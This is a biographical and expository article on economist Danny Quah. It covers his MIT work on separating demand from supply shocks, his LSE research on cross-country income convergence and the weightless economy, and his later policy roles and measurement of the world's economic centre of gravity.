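# Danny Quah: the career and work of an economist at MIT, the London School of Economics and the Lee Kuan Yew School

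## Education and the MIT years, to 1991: separating demand shocks from supply shocks

Danny Quah is an economist from Penang, Malaysia, who works on economic growth, income inequality and the economic relations between states. He holds the Li Ka Shing chair in economics at the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy and directs the school's Asia Competitiveness Institute. He was the school's dean from 2018 to 2025, according to its faculty page, *QUAH, Danny*. Before moving to Singapore, he spent six years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then a quarter of a century at the London School of Economics (LSE). At MIT, he and a colleague, Olivier Blanchard, devised the statistical method for which many economists still know him best.

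### From Penang to MIT

Quah attended Francis Light School and then Penang Free School, and left for Princeton University in August 1976. In an interview with Ooi (2023), *Happy Accidents that Bred Academic Impact and Excellence*, he said a scholarship was "really the only way to go" and recalled leaving before he finished sixth form. But Tan (2010) wrote in *Doing good for society*, a profile first published in the Malaysian newspaper The Star in January 2009, that he left after excelling in the sixth-form examinations. Quah went to Princeton to study engineering, tried physics, and ended up in economics. Quah's online CV (2026) lists a Princeton A.B. in economics, magna cum laude, from June 1980.

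The next few years are harder to reconstruct. In *Danny Quah work bio*, Quah writes that he "studied at Princeton, Minnesota, and Harvard", but his CV lists no degree from Minnesota and gives no dates for his time there. His link to Minnesota was Thomas Sargent, his doctoral supervisor and a later Nobel laureate, who was then helping to rebuild macroeconomics around the idea that people form expectations rationally. According to the profile *Thomas J. Sargent*, from PHBS (the Peking University HSBC Business School), Sargent was on the faculty of the University of Minnesota and advised the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis from 1971 to 1987, and spent 1981–82 as a visiting professor at Harvard. Quah told Ooi that he went with his adviser to the Midwest, where he worked entirely on macroeconomics and econometrics.

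That recollection would put Minnesota after Sargent's year at Harvard, but one piece of work points to an earlier start. While still a graduate student, Quah worked on the appendix to *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (Wallace and Sargent, 1981), a celebrated article which argues that a central bank cannot hold inflation down forever if the government keeps running deficits. The Minneapolis Fed published it in its review in the fall of 1981, just as Sargent arrived at Harvard. So Quah was probably already working with Sargent in Minneapolis before then, though he may also have gone back later. The order in which his work bio lists the three universities fits the earlier start. Their collaboration continued with *A Dynamic Index Model for Large Cross Sections* (Quah and Sargent, 1993), which looked for a compact way to describe the fluctuations common to many economic series. The Minneapolis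 Fed issued an early version as a discussion paper.

Quah became an assistant professor at MIT in July 1985 and received his PhD from Harvard in June 1986 for a thesis titled "Essays in Dynamic Macroeconometrics". In the interview with Ooi he puts the degree before the job, but the dates on his CV are more reliable. He taught MIT's graduate course in time series econometrics until 1988, and most of what he wrote in those years dealt with the problem in that field of how to tell lasting changes in an economy from temporary ones.

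### The problem of mixed shocks

In this literature, a shock is an unforeseen event that moves the economy, such as a fall in spending or a new technology. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser published influential evidence that shocks to American output have lasting effects. On this evidence, when gross national product (GNP) is higher than expected, forecasters should raise their forecasts for every future date, even ten years ahead. Statisticians call a series with this property a unit root process. The finding was hard to reconcile with the older view of a recession as a temporary dip below a steady trend.

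If only one kind of shock moved the economy, economists could conclude that it has lasting effects and would only need to find out what it is. When several kinds are at work, the measured response of output combines their effects, and it can have a lasting part even if the effects of some shocks die away completely. Output figures alone do not contain enough information to separate these effects.

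Blanchard and Quah (1989), in *The Dynamic Effects of Aggregate Demand and Supply Disturbances*, therefore brought in a second series, unemployment. They took quarterly GNP and the unemployment rate of American men aged 20 and over, from the second quarter of 1950 to the last quarter of 1987, and fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several economic series from their own and each other's past values. Write ΔY for the growth of output (the change in its logarithm) and U for the unemployment rate. With averages and trends taken out, the model is

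ΔY(t) = Σ [aₖ ΔY(t−k) + bₖ U(t−k)] + v₁(t)

U(t) = Σ [cₖ ΔY(t−k) + dₖ U(t−k)] + v₂(t)

where k runs over the previous eight quarters. The terms v₁ and v₂ are forecast errors, the part of each quarter's figures that the past did not predict.

Each forecast error is a weighted sum of a demand shock and a supply shock, because either shock can move both output and unemployment within the quarter. If output growth is higher and unemployment lower than the model predicted, for example, the cause could have been a burst of consumer spending or a new technology that firms were quick to exploit. The two errors together involve four unknown weights. Blanchard and Quah assume that the two shocks are uncorrelated and measure each in units of its own standard deviation. The variances of the two errors and the covariance between them then give three equations, and the fourth has to come from economics.

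Blanchard and Quah assume that only supply shocks can have a lasting effect on the level of output, and that neither supply nor demand shocks have a lasting effect on unemployment. After estimating the vector autoregression, they can run it forward from an error of a given size and add up the resulting changes in growth to find the long-run change in the level of output. The demand shock must be the combination of errors for which that sum is zero.

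A small example shows how this settles the matter. Suppose that the two forecast errors are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that one unit of the first changes long-run output by 2 and one unit of the second by 1. A demand shock made of x units of the first error and y of the second must satisfy 2x + y = 0, so y = −2x. For the shock to have unit variance, x² + y² must equal 1, which gives (1, −2)/√5. The supply shock must be uncorrelated with this, so it lies at right angles: (2, 1)/√5. The long-run effects on output are then

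- demand: (2·1 − 1·2)/√5 = 0
- supply: (2·2 + 1·1)/√5 = √5

The signs are a convention, since reversing a shock's sign only changes which direction counts as positive. The combinations can be used to split any quarter's surprise into demand and supply shocks. If both errors equal 1, the demand shock is (1 − 2)/√5, about −0.45, and the supply shock is (2 + 1)/√5, about 1.34. Long-run output rises by 1.34 × √5 = 3, which equals the sum of the two errors' long-run effects (2 + 1). In the American data the errors are correlated, so Blanchard and Quah first convert them to an uncorrelated pair by a standard matrix factorisation and then perform this same rotation.

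Nothing in the algebra requires the words "demand" and "supply". To justify them the authors offer a small Keynesian model in which firms and workers fix wages one period ahead. With d for a shock to the money supply, s for a shock to productivity, and a for the strength with which productivity stimulates spending directly, it reduces to

ΔY(t) = d(t) − d(t−1) + a[s(t) − s(t−1)] + s(t)

U(t) = −d(t) − a·s(t)

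A monetary expansion raises output in the current period because wages cannot yet respond. The term −d(t−1) cancels this entire increase in the next period, while the productivity gain lasts.

### What the estimates showed

Blanchard and Quah estimate that demand shocks have a hump-shaped effect on output, which rises for two to four quarters after a favourable shock and then falls back, while unemployment moves the opposite way. They say this takes two to three years in their introduction and conclusion, but three to five in their discussion of the estimated responses. The effect of a supply shock builds to a peak of about eight times its initial size after about two years, and settles at a plateau after five.

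A favourable supply shock raises unemployment slightly at first. After a few quarters, unemployment falls below its starting level and then returns to it. Blanchard and Quah attribute the initial rise to sticky prices and wages, since higher productivity lets firms meet existing orders with fewer workers until spending catches up. Their illustrative model does not produce this rise in the case they had in mind, where higher productivity directly raises demand and unemployment falls immediately.

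The results also bear on Okun's law, the rule of thumb that a one-point fall in unemployment goes with a rise in output of about 2.5 per cent. Comparing peak responses, Blanchard and Quah put the ratio at slightly over 2 for demand shocks and slightly over 4 for supply shocks. They called the textbook figure a "mongrel coefficient", since it overstates the change in output after a demand shock and understates it after a supply shock.

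They also checked the decomposition against history. Fluctuations in the demand component of output match most of the business-cycle peaks and troughs dated by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The method attributes the recessions of 1974–75 and 1979–80 about equally to demand and supply shocks. In the second recession, a supply shock of −1.7 standard deviations in the spring of 1979 was followed a year later by a demand shock of −3.2. This sequence fits the usual account of the period, in which oil prices rose and then monetary policy tightened. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not a stringent test of the method.

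How much of the movement in output comes from demand is the question on which the paper is weakest, and the authors said so. The method needs both series to fluctuate around stable averages, and in the postwar United States neither quite did. Annual growth averaged 3.62 per cent up to the end of 1973 and 2.43 per cent afterwards, and unemployment drifted up by about three percentage points over the sample. One can remove the break in growth, the drift in unemployment, both or neither before estimating. The choice matters a good deal, as the shares credited to demand show:

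| Treatment of the data | Output, 4 quarters ahead (one-standard-deviation band) | Output, 40 quarters ahead | Unemployment, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth break and unemployment trend removed (base case) | 98% (71–99) | 39% | 80% |
| Only unemployment trend removed | 79% (54–90) | 19% | 96% |
| Only growth break removed | 99% (73–99) | 50% | 80% |
| Neither removed | 39% (17–73) | 5% | 86% |

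Each figure is the percentage of the forecast-error variance at that horizon due to demand shocks; supply shocks account for the rest. Leaving the post-1973 slowdown in the data presumably forces the model to treat it as a run of bad shocks with permanent effects, which are by definition supply shocks. The low figures at 40 quarters are less informative than they seem, because the identifying assumption forces demand's share of output variance towards zero as the horizon lengthens. Blanchard and Quah concluded that demand plays an important part in the short run. All four treatments support that conclusion for unemployment, and three support it for output, where the fourth is compatible with almost any view.

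### Objections and use

Blanchard and Quah listed several reasons their labels might be wrong. Demand shocks could have lasting effects because a change in fiscal policy may alter saving and so the capital stock, or because workers may learn skills during a boom that they keep. Blanchard and Lawrence Summers had also argued that European unemployment might never fully recover from a slump. Blanchard and Quah responded with a continuity proof, which showed that the method is only slightly wrong if the long-run effect of demand is small relative to that of supply, and that the error vanishes as the effect does. This is a good answer for an economy where the effect is small, but the proof doesn't show whether the United States was one. Later work returned to the question, including *Interpreting Permanent and Transitory Shocks to Output* (2004), which deals with the case where demand may matter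 in the long run.

A second difficulty is that two series can yield only two shocks, whereas a real economy has many. In an appendix, Blanchard and Quah constructed an economy with one supply shock and two demand shocks, one of which moved only output and the other only unemployment. Their method found a single demand shock that moved both, although neither of the actual demand shocks did. They proved that the method sorts shocks correctly only if the dynamic relation between output and unemployment is the same across all demand shocks, and likewise across all supply shocks. They thought this was plausible for demand but doubted it for supply, and conceded that with several supply shocks of similar weight the decomposition was "likely to be meaningless". An oil embargo and an invention, for example, may well affect jobs and output in different proportions.

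Lippi and Reichlin (1993), in *The dynamic effects of aggregate demand and supply disturbances*, a comment under the original title, raised a more technical objection, about whether a vector autoregression can recover the true shocks in the first place. A single series is enough to see the problem. Take

x(t) = e(t) + 2e(t−1), where e has variance 1

x(t) = u(t) + ½u(t−1), where u has variance 4

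Both processes have a variance of 5, a covariance of 2 between neighbouring periods and no correlation at longer lags, so no amount of data on variances and covariances can distinguish them. Yet in the first, a shock has its larger effect one period later, as a technology that spreads slowly might, while in the second the larger effect is immediate. An autoregression always produces the second kind, in which the current shock can be calculated from present and past data. Econometricians call this representation fundamental and the first nonfundamental. If the economy is of the nonfundamental kind, the estimated shocks are mixtures of true shocks from different dates, and the estimated responses have the wrong shape.

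The 1989 paper had required the forecast errors to be combinations of the current true shocks, but it introduced this in a single sentence as a technical condition. Blanchard and Quah (1993) replied in *The dynamic effects of aggregate demand and supply disturbances*, which appeared directly after the comment in the same issue of the American Economic Review. As Nason and Cogley (1994) report, Blanchard and Quah noted that their decomposition rules out nonfundamental representations. That is accurate, but the objection still stands logically, because the two series cannot be used to confirm the condition and users of the method have to believe it on economic grounds. This problem affects vector autoregressions in general, and long-run restrictions do not remove it.

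Hofer, Rünstler and Url (1993), in *The Dynamic Effects of Aggregate Demand and Supply Disturbances*, re-examined Blanchard and Quah's results with a wider class of time series models and with other variables in place of unemployment. Crowder (1995), in *The Dynamic Effects of Aggregate Demand and Supply Disturbances*, re-examined the identifying restrictions, starting from Blanchard and Quah's own assumptions about the data. Quah (1995) published a four-page note, *Misinterpreting the dynamic effects of aggregate demand and supply disturbances*, in the same issue of *Economics Letters* as Crowder's paper.

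The method spread regardless. Faust and Leeper (1997) explain why. Earlier researchers had separated shocks by assuming that some variables do not react to others within the same quarter, but theory seldom provides enough assumptions of that kind that everyone accepts. Many economists already believed, however, that demand has no long-run effect on output. At the Bank of England, *Temporary cycles or volatile trends* (1993) applied an extended version of the method to annual output and inflation in 21 industrial countries. Using prices instead of unemployment gives researchers a partial check on whether they have labelled the shocks correctly, because a demand expansion should raise prices and a supply improvement should lower them. Blanchard and Quah had foreseen this advantage when they proposed adding wages and prices to their system.

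More than 2,500 works now cite the 1989 paper, and econometric software includes the "Blanchard-Quah factorization" as a routine. The method is a standard tool with known weaknesses. Its long-run restriction is easy to state and defend, but it concerns the distant future, and four decades of quarterly data contain little information about that. Blanchard and Quah acknowledged in a footnote that inference about long-run behaviour is delicate when the true model's number of lags is unknown.

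### Permanent and transitory income

Two papers that Quah wrote alone in these years pursue the same distinction. The first, *Permanent and Transitory Movements in Labor Income* (Journal of Political Economy, 1990), takes up a puzzle about consumption. If surprises in labour income are permanent, as the unit root evidence suggested, households that plan ahead should adjust their spending by at least the full amount of each surprise, but actual consumption is much smoother than that. Quah's answer was that households know more than the statistician does, in which case the theory predicts smooth consumption. A worker can tell a promotion from a one-off bonus and will spend little of the bonus, while the statistician sees only total income and takes the average surprise to be lasting.

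The second, *The Relative Importance of Permanent and Transitory Components*, began as an MIT working paper in October 1988 and came out in Econometrica in 1992. Many economists were then trying to measure the size of the permanent part of GNP from GNP data alone. Quah showed that the usual measure answers the question only if the permanent part is a random walk, meaning that each lasting change arrives all at once. If lasting changes arrive gradually, the same data are consistent with a permanent part that contributes far less to short-run fluctuations. The random walk assumption therefore biases the result towards finding permanent shocks important. This argument also supports the 1989 method, which lets the effect of a supply shock build up over years and uses a second data series to separate permanent from transitory shocks, because GNP data alone are not enough.

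Quah left MIT in June 1991 for a lectureship at the LSE. He had already started on the subject that would occupy him there. The publication list *Danny Quah*, from RePEc, an index of economics research, includes a 1990 MIT working paper on how economists test whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones.

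## Research at the LSE, 1991 to 2005: income gaps between countries and the weightless economy

Quah soon rose from lecturer to reader (the British rank just below professor) at the LSE, and he became a professor in October 1996. His rank between 1992 and 1996 is unclear because his CV dates "Lecturer, then Reader" from July 1991 to September 1992 and lists no post for the next four years. He was still at the LSE, since his papers of November 1992, November 1995 and February 1996 give its economics department as his address. From 1994 he also ran a programme on national economic performance at the school's Centre for Economic Performance. The "1992" in his CV is probably a slip for "1996", and he probably stayed a reader until his promotion.

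Some of his work in London continued his research at MIT. *Measuring Core Inflation* (1995), written with Shaun Vahey, used a long-run restriction like the one in Blanchard and Quah to separate lasting inflation from temporary price movements. But his main subjects were the income gaps between countries and, from the later 1990s, the economics of goods that weigh nothing.

### Galton's fallacy

Convergence is the hypothesis that poor economies catch up with rich ones. In the early 1990s, researchers usually tested it with a regression that related each country's average growth rate over some decades to its initial income, often along with schooling, investment and other influences. This method was most closely associated with Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin. If growth was lower where initial income was higher, researchers concluded that poor countries were catching up. They estimated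 that gaps closed at about 2 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in 35 years.

In *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, Quah (1993) argued that this conclusion does not follow. The paper, which began as his 1990 MIT working paper, is named after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. The spread of heights in the population need not shrink as a result, so it does not follow that everyone will end up the same height.

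The same thing can happen with incomes. Let y be a country's income relative to the world average, scaled so that the average is 0 and the variance across countries is 1. Suppose that

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + e(t), where e has variance 0.36

Subtracting last period's income from both sides gives growth:

y(t) − y(t−1) = −0.2 y(t−1) + e(t)

A country two units above the average can expect to lose 0.4 units, and one two units below can expect to gain as much. A regression of growth on initial income would give a slope of −0.2, which a researcher would report as convergence. Yet the variance in the next period is still 1, because the pull towards the average cuts it to 0.8² = 0.64 and new shocks add 0.36 by moving other countries to the extremes.

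The gap can even widen while the regression slope stays at −0.2. If the variance starts at 0.5, for example, it rises to 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.68 in the next period. If the variance instead stays at 1, regressing growth on income at the end of the period gives a slope of +0.2, so the same data could be read as evidence of divergence. When Quah measured the spread of incomes across countries more directly, he found a tendency towards divergence.

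He also objected, in a short article for the European Economic Review, that an average growth rate is informative only if each country has a fairly steady path to grow along. Quah (1992), in *Empirical Cross-Section Dynamics in Economic Growth*, fitted a trend to income per head in each of 118 countries from 1962 to 1985 and allowed it to change in 1973–74. After the break, growth was slower in 92 of them, and income fluctuated more around the trend in 85. This was hard to reconcile with the view that the Second World War had pushed countries off their growth paths and that they had been returning to them ever since.

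### Income classes and twin peaks

Quah's alternative, which he called distribution dynamics, follows the whole spread of incomes across countries. In its simplest form, the researcher sorts countries into income classes and counts how often a country in each class moves to another a year later. These frequencies form a transition matrix. Multiplying this year's shares of countries in each class by the matrix predicts next year's shares, and repeating the calculation shows where the shares eventually settle, which statisticians call the ergodic distribution.

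Take three classes and the following yearly probabilities:

| From | To poor | To middle | To rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rich | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The shares stop changing when as many countries enter each class as leave it. Poor countries rise with probability 0.05 and middle ones fall with probability 0.10, so these flows balance when there are twice as many poor countries as middle ones. There are also twice as many rich countries as middle ones, which makes the long-run shares 40 per cent poor, 20 per cent middle and 40 per cent rich. Starting from equal thirds, the middle class shrinks to 30 per cent after a year and 27.5 per cent after two. Even once the shares settle, 2 per cent of all countries leave the poor class each year and another 2 per cent fall into it.

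For his 118 countries Quah used five classes, defined by income per head relative to the world average. Kremer, Onatski and Stock (2001), in *Searching for prosperity*, reprinted his annual estimates:

| Income relative to world average | Falls a class | Stays | Rises a class | Long-run share of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ¼ | – | 97% | 3% | 24% |
| ¼ to ½ | 5% | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| ½ to 1 | 4% | 92% | 4% | 16% |
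| 1 to 2 | 4% | 94% | 2% | 16% |
| Over 2 | 1% | 99% | – | 27% |

Countries seldom change income class in a single year, but over time the small probabilities of moving produce a distribution with a cluster at each end. By 1985, more than half of the countries with incomes between a quarter and a half of the world average in 1962 had dropped into the poorest class, and only 7 per cent had reached the average or better. Over the same period, 95 per cent of the richest countries stayed in the top class.

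Growth rates were less persistent than income levels. A country that outgrew the world by more than 4.5 percentage points in one year had a one-in-three chance of doing so again the next, and a 17 per cent chance of falling into the slowest-growing class. So countries tended to keep their places in the world income distribution even though hardly any of them grew consistently fast or slowly.

Quah warned that the long-run shares extended the tendencies of those 23 years and were not forecasts, since governments might change their policies. The world average also gives more weight to populous countries, while the matrix counts every country once, so a large cluster of countries can be above twice the average only if most of them have small populations.

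Quah (1996) introduced the name three years later in *Twin Peaks*, a review of this line of research. He explained in a footnote that he preferred "twin peaks" to "bimodal" because it has fewer syllables. As supporting evidence that did not depend on a transition matrix, he cited Marco Bianchi, who had tested the shape of the income distribution year by year and found one peak in the early 1960s and two by the late 1980s. Quah's own estimates implied that a country in the poorest 5 per cent would take hundreds of years on average to reach the top, although "growth miracles" like South Korea and Singapore could happen.

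*Twin Peaks* also explains why growth regressions might mislead. Suppose that countries form groups, or "convergence clubs", within which they trade, share ideas and grow alike, and that each country's schooling and political institutions come to match its club. A regression would then make schooling and institutions appear to cause growth, when the real cause was whatever had determined club membership. This was a theoretical possibility, and the matrix alone could not show that clubs kept countries' incomes apart.

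### The dispute over convergence

Sala-i-Martin (1996) defended the regressions in the same issue of the Economic Journal, in *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis*. He distinguished two ideas that Quah accused the literature of confusing. Beta-convergence means that poorer economies grow faster, and sigma-convergence means that the spread of incomes narrows. He found both among the richer countries of the OECD, the American states, the Japanese prefectures and the regions of several European countries. Across 110 countries, he found that the spread had widened, and that poorer economies grew faster only when he allowed for other differences between them. The speed of convergence was close to 2 per cent a year nearly everywhere.

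The two men therefore agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Neither thought that world incomes were drawing together, and Quah (1995), in *Empirics for Economic Growth and Convergence*, accepted that the American states were converging. They differed over whether beta-convergence is worth measuring when the spread is not shrinking. Sala-i-Martin argued that it is, because it captures mobility within the distribution. The coefficient of 0.8 in the worked example above is useful in this way, since it means that a country can expect to lose a fifth of its lead or deficit each period. Quah answered that a regression describes one representative economy, so it cannot show whether the very poorest have any prospect of catching the richest, or whether countries in the middle are splitting into two groups. He called it "a complete puzzle" how a country's approach to its own steady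 state could bear on whether the poor were catching up. Both are right about what their own tool measures, but Quah had the better argument on the question most readers brought to this literature, which was whether the gap was closing.

His long-run distribution was more vulnerable. Michael Kremer, Alexei Onatski and James Stock re-estimated the matrix with data for 1960 to 1996, leaving out countries that depended heavily on oil and minerals. Using annual moves they still found two peaks, but the rich one was now far larger. They then switched to moves over five years, because a country near a boundary can hop back and forth without really changing its position. The Gambia alone accounted for nine moves between the two poorest classes in the annual data, and for three in the five-year data. The long-run shares changed a good deal:

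| Percentage of countries | Poorest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quah, annual moves, 1962–85 | 24 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 27 |
| Kremer and colleagues, annual moves, 1960–96 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 59 |
| Kremer and colleagues, five-year moves | 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 72 |
| Actual distribution in 1996 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 22 |

These figures depend on very few events. In the annual data there were 40 moves up from the poorest class and 56 moves down into it. With seven more moves up and seven fewer down, the poor peak would have disappeared. In the five-year data only one country, Spain, ever left the richest class, and it soon returned. Without that exit, the long-run projection would have put every country in the richest class, with more than twice the average income, which is impossible. The three-class example is just as sensitive. If the chance of dropping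 out of the rich class falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the long-run shares become 15, 8 and 77 per cent.

Kremer and colleagues concluded that they could infer little from the data about the very long run, though they were more confident about the next century. They estimated that covering half the distance to the optimistic end point would take nearly 300 years, and that some measures of inequality between countries would rise for much of that time. The researchers suggested that countries move both ways in the middle of the income distribution but rarely leave the top because governments search for policies that work and stop experimenting once their countries are rich. They noted that 764 country-years of data on countries above twice the world average income included no coups.

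In his published comment, *Discussion of 'Searching for Prosperity'* (2001), Quah replied that a test too weak to reject a single peak was also too weak to reject two. If poverty persisted for centuries on either view, he thought, it was "nitpicking" to argue about infinity. He also denied that the sensitivity was a defect, since a seemingly tiny change in a yearly probability, from 1 to 2 per cent, doubles the number of countries making the move. But he conceded that two peaks found by sorting countries into classes are always an artefact of where the researcher draws the boundaries. For evidence he now relied on methods without fixed classes, such as Bianchi's and those in his own *Empirics for growth and distribution* (1997), though he admitted that there was as yet no theory of statistical inference for them.

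The pattern that Quah extrapolated from 1962–85 to predict twin peaks clearly did not continue unchanged. Kremer returned to the subject with Jack Willis and Yang You in *Converging to Convergence* (2021), which found that poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones since about 2000, even without controlling for other differences. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian dated the change to the mid-1990s in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021). They also found that middle-income countries, the class Quah had described as vanishing, had grown faster than the rest since the mid-1980s. The catch-up is slow, and Galton's fallacy applies to these regressions as much as to the old ones, so faster growth in poor countries does not by itself prove that the spread of incomes between countries has narrowed.

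Quah had begun to study income differences between people as well as between countries. In a transition matrix, China's rise counts as one country's move, even though it changed the lives of more than a billion people. *One Third of the World's Growth and Inequality* (2003) looked at China and India together and found that growth in average incomes affected the distribution of income among their people far more than changes in inequality within either country did.

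### The weightless economy

The summary of *Twin Peaks* already mentions "dematerialized economies" built on software, fast communications and information. Quah thought they strengthened his case for studying how countries interact, because new ideas cross borders far more easily than new factories. He took up the subject directly in "Increasingly weightless economies", published in the Bank of England's Quarterly Bulletin in February 1997. The weightless economy is the part of an economy whose value lies in software, information and other goods without physical mass. A version of the article that he wrote for the UNESCO Courier in December 1998 appeared in 18 languages. Also in 1998, he became director of the LSE's programme for the study of information technology and the weightless economy, which the Andrew Mellon Foundation funded until 2002.

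Quah was more interested in what people consumed than in whether computers were making workers more productive, the question economists mostly asked at the time. In *Technology Dissemination and Economic Growth* (2001) he argued that the important new feature of the "New Economy" was that consumers were buying goods that behave like knowledge, such as software and video entertainment.

*Digital Goods and the New Economy* (2003) gives the fullest account of such goods. Quah defines a digital good as a string of zeros and ones that has economic value, and lists five properties:

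- It is nonrival: one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else.
- It is infinitely expansible, because anyone who has one copy can make any number of others quickly and at almost no cost.
- It is discrete. Half of a computer program is usually worth nothing, and a second copy adds nothing for someone who has the first.
- It is aspatial, which means that it has no particular location.
- It is recombinant: people can combine existing digital goods into new ones with features that none of the originals had.

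Nonrivalry and infinite expansibility are easy to confuse. A lighthouse beam is nonrival because every passing ship can use it, but it is not infinitely expansible because nobody can reproduce it on another coast for free.

These properties undermine the usual argument for property rights. With ordinary goods, ownership and competition together tend to bring the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, and that price both rewards producers and rations the good sensibly. One more copy of a digital good costs almost nothing. Suppose that a program costs £100 to write and nothing to copy, and that ten people value it at £20 each and another ten at £8. At a price of zero all twenty would use it, for a total benefit of £280, but nobody would have a commercial reason to write it. A copyright holder would charge £20 and earn £200, since a price of £8 would bring in only £160. The program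 would then exist, but ten people would go without it even though their copies would cost nothing to make, and £80 of benefit would be lost.

This trade-off between incentive and access was familiar, but Quah went further in *Matching Demand and Supply in a Weightless Economy* (2002), where he concluded that markets with intellectual property rights can produce either too much or too little innovation. If so, stronger protection is not always an improvement, even for a government that cares only about encouraging invention. He also pointed to open-source software, which programmers write and give away, as a working alternative. His analysis does not establish how long a copyright should last, because that depends on costs and tastes that differ from one good to another.

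Quah also argued, less conventionally, that weak demand can hold back growth. Economists usually look for the limits to long-run growth on the supply side, in capital, skills and the pace of invention. In *The Weightless Economy in Economic Development* (1999), Quah built a model in which people need education to use complicated goods as well as to make them. If too few people are able or willing to use a new product, its inventors have little reason to improve it. His historical example was fourteenth-century China, which had much of the necessary technology but no industrial revolution. The example is suggestive but a weak test of the model, since historians have also explained the failure to industrialise by institutions, coal, wages and much else. Quah presented the idea to a general audience in Newsweek in December 2005, under the title "The excess supply of knowledge".

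Firms that make digital goods crowd into a few places, even though the goods have no location and the firms should be able to settle anywhere. Quah studied this puzzle in *Internet Cluster Emergence* (2000) and *Spatial Agglomeration Dynamics* (2002), and his interest in where economic activity takes place later led him to calculate the world's economic centre of gravity. He also became prominent in the profession in Europe. He chaired the programme of the European Economic Association's congress in 2000, and the association elected him a fellow in 2004.

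## Head of department and public economist, 2006 to 2016: the world economy's shift to the east

Quah headed the LSE's economics department from August 2006 to September 2009, a term that began in a boom and ended just after the worst of the financial crisis. According to his CV, during these years he also co-edited an Oxford handbook on information and communication technologies, wrote with Giuseppe Arbia and Giuseppe Espa on statistical methods for studying clusters of firms, and, in 2008, returned to teaching graduate macroeconomics. He also began writing and lecturing about the crisis for the public. In November 2008 he wrote a column on the "global savings glut", the theory that heavy saving in Asia and the oil-exporting countries had pushed down Western interest rates and fed the boom.

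His later posts at the LSE took him further towards the politics of the world economy. He was co-director of LSE Global Governance, a research centre, from October 2009 to July 2011, and Kuwait Professor from January 2012 to July 2014. In August 2013 he also became Professor of Economics and International Development. A year later he became the first director of the Saw Swee Hock Southeast Asia Centre, named after the Singaporean statistician who paid for it and with whom Quah had edited a book, *The Politics of Knowledge*, in 2009. From January 2010 he held a visiting chair at the National University of Singapore alongside these posts. His CV lists several pages of columns and public lectures for the decade, but only two articles in academic journals, the ones on clusters of firms and the world's economic centre of gravity.

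### Advising in London and Kuala Lumpur

From 2006 to 2010 Quah was specialist adviser on monetary policy to the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons, which questions the governor of the Bank of England and the other members of its interest-rate committee. Specialist advisers brief the MPs before hearings and help with reports. Quah's work on core inflation and, with the Bank's Andrew Haldane, on the relation between unemployment and inflation in Britain made him a natural choice. In April 2007 the governor had to write the first open letter explaining why inflation was more than a percentage point off target, and by March 2009 the Bank had cut its rate to 0.5 per cent and started buying government bonds with newly created money. Quah's influence is hard to trace because advisers brief in private and the Treasury Committee's reports give its members' views.

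Quah sat on Malaysia's National Economic Advisory Council from July 2009 to May 2011. The prime minister, Najib Razak, had set it up to find a way out of the slow growth that followed the Asian crisis of 1997–98. The council published its New Economic Model in two parts in 2010. It wanted Malaysia to reach an income of at least US$15,000 a head by 2020, roughly double the level at the time, with more private investment, fewer subsidies and less reliance on cheap foreign labour. Malays and other indigenous groups had enjoyed preferences since 1971, and the council's most contentious proposal was to direct help to the poorest 40 per cent of households, whatever their ethnicity.

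Quah argued for the plan in an April 2010 column, "Malaysia's new economic model: Making choices", which ran in two English-language newspapers and, in Chinese, in the Sin Chew Daily. Two weeks later he lectured in Kuala Lumpur on the next steps.

The government took up much of the growth programme but backed down on reforming ethnic preferences after Malay groups protested, and in 2013 Najib announced new ones. In 2019, before the pandemic, income per head was about US$11,000, well short of the target, though much of the shortfall came from the ringgit's fall. At the 2010 exchange rate, it would have been about US$14,000. The model therefore came closer to its growth target than to reforming affirmative action, but it is doubtful how much of the growth was due to the council. Quah later wrote in The Diplomat about the scandal at 1MDB, the state investment fund whose looting helped bring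 Najib down.

### Finding the centre

Quah called the change he was lecturing about "the Great Shift East", and measured it using the world's economic centre of gravity, which is the average location of economic activity with each place weighted by its output. Two economists in Switzerland, Grether and Mathys, had already calculated one in *Is the world's economic centre of gravity already in Asia?* They used 392 cities of more than a million people in 80 countries, and divided each country's output among its cities in proportion to their population. This left out the countryside and many small economies. In *The global economy's shifting centre of gravity* (2011), Quah set out to include all the world's output. He used 483 urban locations and added one point for the rural economy of each of 210 countries, almost 700 points in all.

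One cannot simply average the longitudes. Two towns on the equator at 179° east and 179° west are about 220 km apart, but their average longitude is 0°, on the far side of the world. The calculation therefore treats the Earth as a ball. With its radius as the unit of length, a place at latitude φ and longitude λ has the coordinates

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

and the centre of gravity is the average of each coordinate, weighted by the places' shares of world output.

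Two cities on the equator, one at longitude 0° and one at 90° east, have positions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the first produces three times as much as the second, the centre is at (0.75, 0.25, 0), and its longitude is the angle whose tangent is 0.25/0.75, about 18°. If the second city catches up, the centre moves to (0.5, 0.5, 0), at 45°. Both points are underground, at 79 and 71 per cent of the Earth's radius from its middle, so the last step is to project the centre to the surface.

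Quah found that the world's economic centre of gravity was in the mid-Atlantic in 1980, because North America and western Europe produced so much of the world's output. By 2008 it had moved to a point east of Helsinki and Bucharest. Extrapolating growth in the locations he studied, he projected that by 2050 it would lie between India and China, 9,300 km from its 1980 position, or about one and a half times the Earth's radius. The article appeared in Global Policy and won the 2011 best article prize from the journal and the Global Public Policy Network.

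### Projection, prices and growth rates

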